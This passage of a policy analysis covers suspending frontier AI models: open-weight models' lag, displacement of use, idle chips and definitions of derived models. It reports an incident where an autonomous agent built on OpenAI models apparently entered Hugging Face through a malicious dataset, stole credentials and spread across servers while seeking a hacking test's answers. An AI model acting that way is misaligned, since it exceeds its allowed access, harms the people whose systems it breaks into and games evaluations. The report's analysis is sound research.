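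The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar range in its own tests in July. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 had five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks and did about as well as closed models from 4 months earlier. The institute also tested models on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack alone. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older.

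AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. In its internal tests of models from most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months, so by its measure the lag had shrunk. But AISI warned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The gap also depends on the type of hacking. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own results comparing GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The two were about level at finding vulnerabilities, with 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5, but GLM-5.3 trailed at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on one benchmark, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 tasks on another with a six-hour limit, compared with 247.

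A model half a year behind is still dangerous. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, and weaker models are cheap enough to use in large numbers. AISI estimated that one long run on its networks costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

### Closed models that have not been released

Epoch AI can score a model only if enough benchmark results are public. Leading closed developers withhold some of their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the index omits them.

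In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations without putting it on general sale. scaling01 converts Anthropic's own capability score for the model into an ECI of about 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. On the day of that limited release, the best public closed model scored 158.5 and the best open-weight model scored 150.9. Counting Mythos Preview widens the gap between closed and open-weight models from just under 8 points to about 10. The gap in months stays the same, because closed models had passed 150.9 long before.

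Unreleased models matter more for estimating how long open-weight models will take to reach today's best closed model, which past lags can't show directly. scaling01 extended Moonshot's and Z.ai's trends and projected that both companies would reach 161 points in late December 2026, more than eight and a half months after Mythos Preview's limited release. The trend for all Chinese models gave March 2027, 11 months after that release. These dates may be too late, because the projection used a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that was almost 2 points below the one in Epoch AI's September table. However, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, and counting from then adds six weeks to each lag.

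A pledge should therefore state whether its "frontier" includes unreleased models. What customers lose on the day of a suspension depends on the released models, but measuring the signatories' full lead requires counting the unreleased ones.

### Models that run at home

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The September 2026 table allows a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, scores 145.0 and needs about 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which fits on a high-end gaming card. OpenAI's o3 was the first closed model to pass that score, in April 2025, almost exactly a year earlier. Google's Gemma 4 31B, also from April 2026, scores 142.4 and was more than 15 months behind the closed frontier.

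In spring 2026, the better of these two models still lagged closed models by about a year, though its score is too imprecise to show whether the lag has changed. The Qwen model's 90% interval, from 142 to 148, corresponds to a lag of 8 to 16 months. It scored more than 13 points below the best closed model of the time. If the signatories suspend a closed model soon after its release, people with rented servers could have an equally capable model in about half a year, and people with gaming computers in about a year.

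### How long a frozen frontier would stay ahead

Suppose the signatories suspend all the best closed models on the same day, no closed developer releases anything better, and open-weight developers carry on as before. If the gap is 8 points and open-weight models gain 14 points a year, then:

months to close the gap = 12 × 8 ÷ 14 ≈ 7

Epoch AI's average lag gives a shorter estimate of 4 months, if open-weight models follow the closed models' path with the same delay. This estimate uses the same generous rule for ties. The lag is also measured from the closed model's release, so if the best suspended model had already been on sale for two months, open-weight models would catch up only two months after the suspension.

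The rate of 14 points a year comes from closed models. The best open-weight models improved by about 12 points a year between R1 and Kimi K3. Their progress might slow further if they depend on closed models for training material, and the table includes two guesses at the size of that slowdown.

| Gap at the start | Open-weight progress per year | Where the rate comes from | Months to close |
|---|---|---|---|
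| 8 points | 14 points | Closed frontier since September 2024 | 7 |
| 8 points | 12 points | Best open-weight models, January 2025 to July 2026 | 8 |
| 8 points | 9 points | The same, with a quarter of progress lost | 11 |
| 8 points | 6 points | The same, with half of progress lost | 16 |
| 17 points | 14 points | Closed frontier since September 2024 | 15 |
| 17 points | 12 points | Best open-weight models, January 2025 to July 2026 | 17 |

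How long a suspension stays effective depends as much on the initial gap between the suspended models and the open-weight ones as on how fast the open-weight models catch up. A suspension could stay effective for over a year if it begins just after a leap like Fable 5.2's, but might have only a few months if it begins just after a strong open-weight release.

Progress also comes in jumps. The best open-weight score in Epoch AI's table rose by only 1 point between Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, then by 5 points with Kimi K3 a month later. An open-weight developer could have a finished model ready when the suspension starts and publish it a week later. Averages are therefore a poor basis for a fixed end date. A pledge could instead require the signatories to test each major open-weight release against the suspended models.

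### What followers lose when closed models go offline

A suspension also cuts off some of the data that open-weight developers train their models on. The effect would take time to appear, because developers could keep training on any Claude or GPT answers they had already collected. They would have to get new answers from each other's models or from closed services outside the pledge.

How much this would slow them depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation, which outsiders can't measure directly. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic argued that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, and lets Chinese companies build far better models than their supply of chips would normally allow. It thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns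 for tighter chip controls, so it benefits if people accept this account. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said on 22 July that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5.

Distillation from Fable 5 is unlikely to fully explain Kimi K3's capabilities, because Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Moonshot could have collected Fable 5's answers in that time for the last stages of training, but training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch very probably takes longer. Moonshot may also have used earlier Claude models. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* says distillation is clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it, and notes that Kimi K3's preliminary ECI lies exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models.

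Moonshot has also made technical advances that it couldn't have gotten from copied answers. It changed its model's layers so that each can draw selectively on the results of earlier ones. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this design matched a standard one while using 20% less computing power in training, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

scaling01 suggests a way to look for distillation from outside. Closed services block many questions about hacking and biological weapons, so a model that had learned mainly from their answers should be weaker in those fields than in ordinary programming. GLM-5.2 fits the pattern. It was close to Opus 4.8 on many of the programming benchmarks that Z.ai reported, but only level with the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* sees a possible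 sign of distillation in Kimi K3's weakness at hacking and mathematics. The mathematics is less convincing, since closed services answer mathematical questions freely and Moonshot could have copied those answers too.

noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's claim that all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the stage that refines a model after its basic training. Because a developer can easily train on another model's answers at that stage, the claim doesn't rule out distillation. But GLM-5.3 improved markedly at hacking, where closed services reveal the least, so Z.ai probably achieved much of that improvement by its own methods.

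The evidence is consistent with distillation contributing some, but far from all, of open-weight developers' progress. A reasonable guess is that they would lose a quarter of their speed without it. Losing half is an optimistic guess from the signatories' point of view. With an 8-point gap, they would take 11 to 16 months to catch up, compared with 8 months if distillation made no difference.

### Suspending today's systems or also halting training

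A suspension pledge by itself doesn't stop closed models from improving, because signatories can keep training new ones while their products are offline. Suppose the signatories start 8 points ahead of open-weight models and suspend their products for 8 months. During that time, the models they are training improve at 14 points a year and open-weight models at 12. The open-weight models match the suspended ones just as the suspension ends, but the signatories return with new models about 9 points ahead of the open-weight ones, so they have kept their lead.

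That outcome protects the companies' position more than it protects the public. If they suspended their models because anyone with such capabilities could cause serious harm, the suspension stops protecting the public once an open-weight model reaches the same level, however good the signatories' unreleased models have become. The relevant gap is therefore between the best open-weight model and the dangerous level, which may be much smaller than the gap between that model and the frontier.

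If the signatories also stop training, open-weight models could overtake theirs. At 12 points a year, open-weight models would catch up after 8 months and be 4 points ahead after a year. It is less certain that they would overtake than that they would catch up. scaling01 notes that following is easier than leading because the leader has already shown which directions work, and open-weight developers would no longer have a leader to follow once they were in front. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies can't build more powerful models than American ones without American chips. If it is right, open-weight progress would slow near the old frontier, unless developers with a better supply of chips published their own weights.

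## Estimating how much use moves to open-weight models

When a closed model goes offline, some of its users wait for it to return or do the work themselves, and others switch to a model that is still running. This switching, called displacement, can cancel part of the suspension's benefit and, in bad cases, leave the outcome worse than if the model had stayed online.

### The calculation

Let s be the share of suspended use that moves to remaining models. Let h be the risk that each unit of use carries on a remaining model, compared with the same unit on the suspended one. If the suspended use originally carried a risk of 1, the use that moves carries a risk of s × h, so:

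share of the original risk removed = 1 − s·h

Two invented cases show how widely the result can vary. If 40% of use moves and each unit is half as risky as before, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the original risk remains, so the pledge removes 80% of it. If 80% moves and each unit is 1.5 times as risky, the result is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the pledge adds 20%. When 80% of use moves (s = 0.8), a suspension increases risk if each unit becomes more than 1.25 times as risky (h > 1.25).

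The unit of use should be a completed task, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same work. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog article on model traffic, reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 uses 16,000. If every GPT-5.5 user moved to GLM-5.2 and did the same work, counting tokens would give an s of 2.6.

The estimate also depends on who moves. Suppose deliberate attackers account for 90% of the risk and ordinary users' accidents account for the other 10%. If 90% of the attackers and 30% of the ordinary users would switch models, s in the formula is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, even if attackers are a tiny fraction of all users and overall traffic figures show that few people moved.

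h is lower for weaker models, since an attacker using one fails more often and on longer tasks. If the signatories are suspending a model because of a defect peculiar to it, h is close to zero for unrelated models. The lack of monitoring and the ease of removing safeguards raise h. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) reports that Amodei made a similar point in July 2026, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) records earlier warnings of the same kind.

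Missing safeguards can outweigh a large loss of capability. A closed service might block nine in ten harmful requests, while an open-weight model blocks none but is only a fifth as useful to an attacker. The average harmful request would then do twice as much damage on the open-weight model (0.2 against 0.1), so h would be 2. But an attacker whose requests were mostly blocked had good reason to use the open-weight model before the suspension, and someone who has already moved adds nothing to s. The suspension mainly displaces attackers who had found ways around the closed service's filters, and the open-weight model may well be less useful to them.

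### What current usage shares show

No public data cover all AI use. The best figures come from OpenRouter and AI Gateway, a similar service from the web-hosting company Vercel.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned more than 95% of the revenue, though they cost about six times as much as open models on average. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from the same platform and found that open-weight models had reached about a third of use by late 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the share stayed below 30% throughout the period it studied and fell after August 2025.

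The share then rose quickly in 2026. The table draws on two of Vercel's monthly reports, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figure comes from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), and the last row comes from the investor Tunguz.

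| Period | Platform | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | About 20% | Under 5% | Nagle and Yue |
| Late 2025 | OpenRouter | About a third | Not given | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
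| 22 August 2026 | Vercel | 62%, a record for one day | Not given | Constellation Research |
| Mid-2026 | OpenRouter | 69% of the traffic classified | Not given | Tunguz |

These platforms are a small and unusual part of the market. OpenRouter carries about 1% of the world's spending on running models, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that its users are more willing than most to use open models. Neither platform covers local copies or chatbot subscriptions, which are how most people use AI. A broader measure, based on companies that use the payments firm Ramp, gives a much lower figure. Fortune (2026) reports that 6.1% of those that bought AI in July paid for a platform that serves open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January.

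Token shares and spending shares differ because customers send their cheap, routine work to open-weight models. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter in mid-July. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) explains that most corporate work doesn't need the strongest model. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic had 30% of July's tokens but 65% of the spending, and more than 80% of the spending on coding agents. A suspension would displace this harder work, which customers had so far kept on closed models despite the price.

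These shares show what people choose while closed models are available, and a suspension removes that choice, so none of them is an estimate of s. Nagle and Yue found many customers using closed models even where an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They suggest switching costs, brand loyalty, distrust of foreign models and lack of information as possible reasons. Brand loyalty would matter little once the brand is offline, so s would probably be higher than market behaviour suggests, but switching costs and distrust would remain.

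### What users did when closed models disappeared

The closest thing to a test of a suspension came in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 worldwide three days after its release on 9 June. Access resumed on 1 July. During those weeks, Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 20.7% to 17.6% over the same period, while GLM-5.2's rose from zero to 6.7%.

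*A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic OpenAI*, published in The Standard, reports that some experts told Reuters the American restrictions had increased demand for GLM-5.2. The traffic figures allow a rough check. By the last week of June, GLM-5.2 was handling about 2.1 trillion tokens a week, while Anthropic's weekly volume had fallen by only 0.3 trillion. If Anthropic had kept its earlier share of the growing market, it would have handled about 1 trillion more than it did. Even if all of those tokens had gone to GLM-5.2, they would explain less than half of its traffic. The rest came from other models or from new use, and a cheap, capable new model would have drawn users even without a suspension.

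A joint suspension would probably move more use to open-weight models than this episode did. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few companies had built anything on it, and its users could switch to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A pledge among all the leading closed developers would take that option away. If one large developer stayed out, much of the displaced use would go to its closed models and less to open-weight ones.

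An earlier withdrawal had a different result. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in spring 2023, and *Beyond Code* (2025) tested whether Italian programmers moved to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. If they had, the ban should have hurt less in projects where Copilot worked well. The effects were about the same in projects that Copilot covered and those it didn't, so the paper found no evidence of substantial substitution. But there was little to switch to at the time. Anthropic didn't launch its Claude assistant in Europe until May 2024, and Meta had offered the first LLaMA weights only to researchers. The Italian case is therefore a guide to s when substitutes are poor, which they no longer are.

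Some users don't accept a substitute even when there is one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, restored it after users objected, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026) studied 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep it in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, and found that people valued habits and a relationship built up over long use, and doubted that the newer model was an adequate replacement. Wu collected only posts with the campaign's hashtag, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common these views were. The posts do suggest that some chatbot use would stop rather than move to another model, and that companies would face pressure to end a suspension early.

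Ordinary outages are less useful evidence for a drafter, because people who expect a service back the same day have little reason to rebuild their work around another one. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) notes one such outage in November 2025, when a fault at the network company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT.

### How long a move takes

Software that reaches models through a gateway can switch between them in a minute. Vercel describes the switch as a one-line change and says that three in five of its larger customers moved at least a quarter of their use between models in July. These customers are the best prepared to switch.

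Most software does not switch models easily. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved an application off a model retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Of the late changes, 9% came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. In 94% of cases, programmers had written the model's name directly into the source code.

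Switching models usually took little work. Applications that only send prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code, and those that let a model use tools needed 63. Those built on a fine-tuned model needed 693, because the old fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new model.

Only 8% of the moves in Kim's data went to a different company. This figure is a poor guide to a suspension, since the retiring company had normally offered a successor and most customers took it. The timing is more useful, but many projects on GitHub are hobbies or abandoned, and Kim's coders judged only 40% of the late changes to be repairs of something in production. A business losing money every hour would move faster, while a large regulated one might move more slowly, because replacing a company's AI system typically takes several months, a former Hugging Face manager told Reuters, and some banks and security firms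 won't use Chinese models at all.

The next table combines Kim's timing with an assumption that 80% of suspended use would eventually move. It illustrates how s grows, using the same two values of h as earlier.

| Time since suspension | s | Risk removed if h = 0.5 | Risk removed if h = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.07 | 96% | 89% |
| One month | 0.22 | 89% | 68% |
| Three months | 0.44 | 78% | 34% |
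| Eventually | 0.80 | 60% | −20% |

Under these assumptions, a short suspension works even if the remaining models are considerably more dangerous, but a long one may not. Attackers who have prepared a second model are an exception because they can switch to it within minutes.

Advance notice changes when customers move. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building applications, and only 13% of moves came after the shutdown. For Anthropic's models, whose users had 60 to 114 days' notice, the figure was 89%. Warning customers of a suspension would therefore spare them disruption but raise s on the first day.

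### The chips that a suspension leaves idle

Users who move to open-weight models need chips to run them, and spare chips are scarce. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

Suppose, for illustration, that the signatories' models handle 90 units of the world's AI use and open-weight models handle 10. If the hosts of open-weight models could serve a fifth more than they do now, they could take on 2 more units, so s, the share of the signatories' use that moves to open-weight models, could be at most 2 ÷ 90, or about 2%. But the suspension also idles the chips that served the 90 units. If a quarter of those chips went to open-weight models, and each did as much work as before, they could serve another 22.5 units, raising the ceiling on s to 27%. With half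 the chips, the ceiling would be 52%. So s could depend more on what happens to the idle chips than on how easily customers can rewrite their software.

Cloud companies are well placed to switch their servers to open-weight models. According to Demirer and colleagues, Amazon and Google rent out computing power and sell access to Anthropic's models, Microsoft does the same for OpenAI's, and all three also serve other developers' models. If a closed developer pays only for what it uses, the cloud company loses income as soon as the developer suspends its models, and will look for another customer for the servers. That customer can load an open-weight model and start selling access the same day. The number of companies serving models, most of them open-weight, grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, so there would be many potential customers. The sudden supply of servers would also lower rental prices,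 making open-weight models even cheaper.

Some chips would be harder to reuse. Anthropic relies partly on chips that Amazon designed, and an open-weight model needs suitable software to run on those. Long-term contracts can also keep a server reserved for a developer that isn't using it.

A pledge could first require each signatory to report who owns the chips that run its suspended models, what the contracts allow, and how much computing power the models use, in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power). The signatories could then promise to keep paying for reserved servers and leave them idle. This might be tolerable for two weeks, but a six-month suspension would be very expensive, and a company with no income from its products might not survive it.

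The companies could instead use the chips themselves. Training new models would keep the hardware away from hosts, but it would also speed up the development that some signatories may want to slow. Safety testing and research on the suspended model would avoid this, but probably couldn't use all the servers. If the pledge doesn't specify how the chips should be used, each company will decide for itself, and will most likely choose training.

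Google both develops closed models and rents out chips, so it could honour a pledge by withdrawing Gemini and then rent the same servers to hosts of open-weight models. Drafters can close this gap by applying the rule on idle chips to a signatory's whole corporate group. Competition law could be an obstacle here too, so the signatories would need government approval or a narrower rule, such as one that releases chips only to hosts that monitor use.

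### Open-weight models as a fallback

Displacement also has benefits. If a hospital can move its record-keeping to an open-weight model when its usual service goes offline, the suspension harms patients less and the government has less reason to demand an end to it. Signatories are also more likely to honour a pledge that doesn't shut down essential services.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an open-weight model filling such a gap. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software. The agent then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company noticed the attack because it already used language models to sort security alerts.

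Its staff then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The closed models' safety filters blocked the log because it was full of real attack commands. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says that OpenAI contacted the company that day to ask whether it had been affected by the attack, and realised on 20 July that an incident it was investigating internally was the same one. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes Hugging Face's later technical report, which attributes the intrusion to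 an agent running on a combination of OpenAI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym.

Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack after detecting it, and doesn't name the model behind the detection. This account is more modest than commentators' claim that GLM-5.2 saved the company from OpenAI's strongest model. Hugging Face also says the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before an incident happens.

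The closed models stayed online throughout and refused only one kind of work. A suspension would take them away from every defender at once, for every kind of work, so the advice applies more strongly. Signatories could agree in advance on which open-weight models are good enough for hospitals, utilities and security teams, pay for testing them, and reserve some of the idle chips to run them. These organisations would also need to rehearse switching models. In Kim's data, applications that already had software for switching between models needed fairly small fixes, but 70% of those fixes still came after the shutdown, almost the same share as for other applications.

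Preparing a fallback deliberately raises s, the share of use that moves to open-weight models, but this can be worthwhile if it lowers h, the risk per unit of that use relative to the suspended model. If 80% of use moves to hosts that watch for misuse, and h is 0.3, the pledge removes 76% of the original risk. If only 40% moves, but to unmonitored copies with an h of 1.5, it removes 40%. Drafters should therefore care about where displaced users go at least as much as how many there are.

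The signatories have a commercial reason to want the opposite, because customers who move to a good fallback may stay with it. Closed developers have a lot to lose because they earn a large share of revenue. When Fable 5 came back in July, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to the level before the suspension, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. Vercel doesn't report where the earlier teams went. They had used the model for only a few days, and some may have stayed with Opus 4.8, so the figure doesn't measure how many customers Anthropic lost to open-weight models.

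A company deciding whether to sign would want that number. Signatories could collect it by agreeing to report, after any suspension, what share of their previous customers returned and how long they took. For now, Kim's timings suggest that signatories would lose relatively few of the customers who build software on their models if a suspension lasted under a month, because most of those customers would not yet have rewritten their software.

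## Deciding which fine-tuned and derived models a pledge covers

A signatory could switch off a model, fine-tune it and start selling it again the next day under a new name. A pledge therefore has to define how much someone can change a model before the pledge stops covering it.

The definition also matters for other copies. Closed developers run versions of their models that customers have fine-tuned on the developers' servers, and some sell small models that they distilled from larger ones. Other companies build closed products on open-weight models. A company that hosts open-weight models and agrees to join a suspension has to know which altered versions in its catalogue to withdraw.

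Five kinds of derivative model raise most of the difficulties: quantized copies, light fine-tunes, merges, heavily retrained models and distilled models. A light fine-tune adds perhaps a few hours of training on one server, while a heavily retrained model gets an amount of extra training comparable to the original's. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually by some form of averaging. These models are normally fine-tuned versions of the same original, and merging them takes almost no computing power.

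### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest pledge names a model. This leaves little to argue about in what the pledge covers, especially if the text includes a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. But quantizing the weights changes the checksum, and people who fine-tune a model usually rename it. Adding "at any precision" to the pledge covers quantized copies but not the other four cases.

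A pledge can instead cover every model that started from a named model's weights. This includes fine-tunes, merges and retrained models, however much training their makers added. It leaves out distilled models unless the pledge also covers training on a covered model's outputs. That addition needs a limit, because chatbot answers are all over the web and most new models have probably learned from some of them. A drafter could restrict it to deliberate, large-scale collection of answers.

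A pledge that covers every descendant of a suspended model would also cover some harmless ones. Meta made Llama 3.2-1B by pruning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, cutting parts away and training what was left. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues traced each layer of the small model to a layer of the large one in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). If the signatories suspended a large model because of its skill at hacking, a descendant small enough to run on a phone would probably be too weak to be dangerous.

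Under a compute rule, a modified model still counts as the original until someone has used more than a set amount of computing power to change it. Quantized copies and light fine-tunes stay covered, and a heavily retrained model becomes a new one. The rule works badly for merges, which need hardly any computing power and have more than one original. It also misses distilled models, which count at most as modified versions of the model they started from, not of the model they were trained to imitate. Computing power is also a poor guide to how much a change matters, since a few hours of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

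A capability rule covers any model that scores above a threshold on an agreed test, whatever its origin. It includes capable distilled models without extra wording and excludes derivatives too weak to be dangerous. It also covers unrelated models, which is appropriate if the signatories fear the capability itself but too broad if they are responding to a flaw in one model. The main drawback is the amount of testing required. Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, and most have probably never been seriously tested for hacking or biology capabilities.

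| Case | Named model | Descent | Compute used to modify | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | Only if the text includes other precisions | Covered | Covered | Covered if it still scores above the threshold |
| Light fine-tune | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered if above the threshold |
| Merge of two models | Missed | Covered, if one covered parent is enough | Unclear | Covered if above the threshold |
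| Heavily retrained model | Missed | Covered | Missed | Covered if above the threshold |
| Distilled model | Missed | Missed, unless the text adds training on outputs | Missed | Covered if above the threshold |
| Wrongly included | Almost nothing | Weak or repaired descendants | Light fine-tunes that fixed the problem | Unrelated models, if the concern is one model's flaw |

Which derived models a pledge should cover depends on the reason for the suspension. Derivatives often inherit defects, so a pledge to suspend a defective model can also cover models built from its weights and models distilled from it at large scale. A derivative would be exempt if its maker ran the test that exposed the defect and the derivative passed.

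If a pledge targets a dangerous capability, whether it covers a model should depend on the model's score on a test of that capability. The pledge can still presume that every light fine-tune, merge or quantized copy of a covered model has the capability until somebody shows otherwise. This spares the signatories thousands of tests and stops anyone from relaunching a suspended model overnight as a modified copy. In an emergency there is no time for testing, so the signatories need a list of covered models that they drew up beforehand and keep current.

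### California's derivatives and its "full shutdown"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains an unusually detailed legal definition of a derivative model, but it never became law. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, according to Longterm Wiki.

The bill determined coverage by how much compute a model's training used and which model it was derived from. A "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Its derivatives included unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. A fine-tuned copy was also a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning that exceeded that level and cost more than $10 million created a new covered model, and whoever did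 it took on a developer's duties.

A quantized copy would have counted as a derivative under this definition. A merged model probably would have too, because the bill defined fine-tuning as exposing a model to additional data, and merging uses no additional data. A retrained model would have become the responsibility of whoever retrained it if the retraining was large enough. A distilled model is not a copy, so the bill would have covered it only if its own training crossed the main threshold.

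SB 1047's clause on fine-tuned copies describes fine-tuning that uses no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this means that a fine-tune that cost $500 isn't a derivative. The legislators presumably meant to include such fine-tunes, and thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, reads the operations figure as the amount of computing at which a fine-tune stops being a derivative. A pledge based on this clause should leave out the cost condition.

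Before training a covered model, developers also had to build the means for a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the model's training, as well as the model and all its derivatives if they were "controlled by a developer". The shutdown therefore didn't cover derivatives such as a copy downloaded to someone else's server.

The bill dealt with those copies mainly before release. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and had to test what people might do by modifying the model. A separate clause required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines their biggest customers used to train or run models.

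A pledge can separate the two ideas in the same way, by defining derivatives broadly for the purposes of listing, testing and warning hosts, but promising to switch off only the copies that a signatory controls. It then needs to define "control". A developer clearly controls a customer's fine-tuned version if it holds the weights and runs the servers. If the copy is in the customer's own data centre, the developer's control depends on the contract and on what the software allows. A licence alone gives very little control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models had served Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

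Later state laws treated derived models differently. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no shutdown requirement. It sets its main threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025, which was later amended, included models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Few other legal texts treat a distilled model as a derivative of the original.

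### The European Commission's one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

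Take a model with 100 billion parameters that its developer trained on 10 trillion tokens. A common approximation gives:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

The threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model, or 2 × 10^24 operations. To cross it, a company would have to train the whole model on more than 3.3 trillion additional tokens. A fine-tune on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 operations, a ten-thousandth of the original compute. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission therefore expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold.

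If a company that modifies a model doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power training the original model took, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other models.

California's limit was fixed at 3 × 10^25 operations, while the Commission's is a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two limits are close, since the Commission's is 3.3 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27, California's limit would be 3% of the original compute, compared with 33% for the Commission's.

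The Commission intended the one-third criterion to settle who must write the documentation and assess the risks, not whether two models share a danger. Its guidelines describe training compute as an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. A pledge that adopted the criterion would also have to account for successive modifications. If one company modifies a model using 30% of the original training compute, and a second company then uses another 30%, neither exceeds the threshold alone, although together they do.

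Llemma, an open-weight mathematics model, is a real example of training that accumulated in this way. According to Zhu and colleagues, it was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's training, or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. That is more than a third, but Meta did much of this training when it made Code Llama, the model Llemma started from, and Llemma's developers added much less than a third.

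Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the threshold applies only to downstream companies. Anything the original provider adds to the model after its main training run counts as part of the same model. This rule would suit a suspension pledge well because a signatory couldn't escape the pledge by retraining its own model, though it would need some way to show that it had fixed the problem.

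### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

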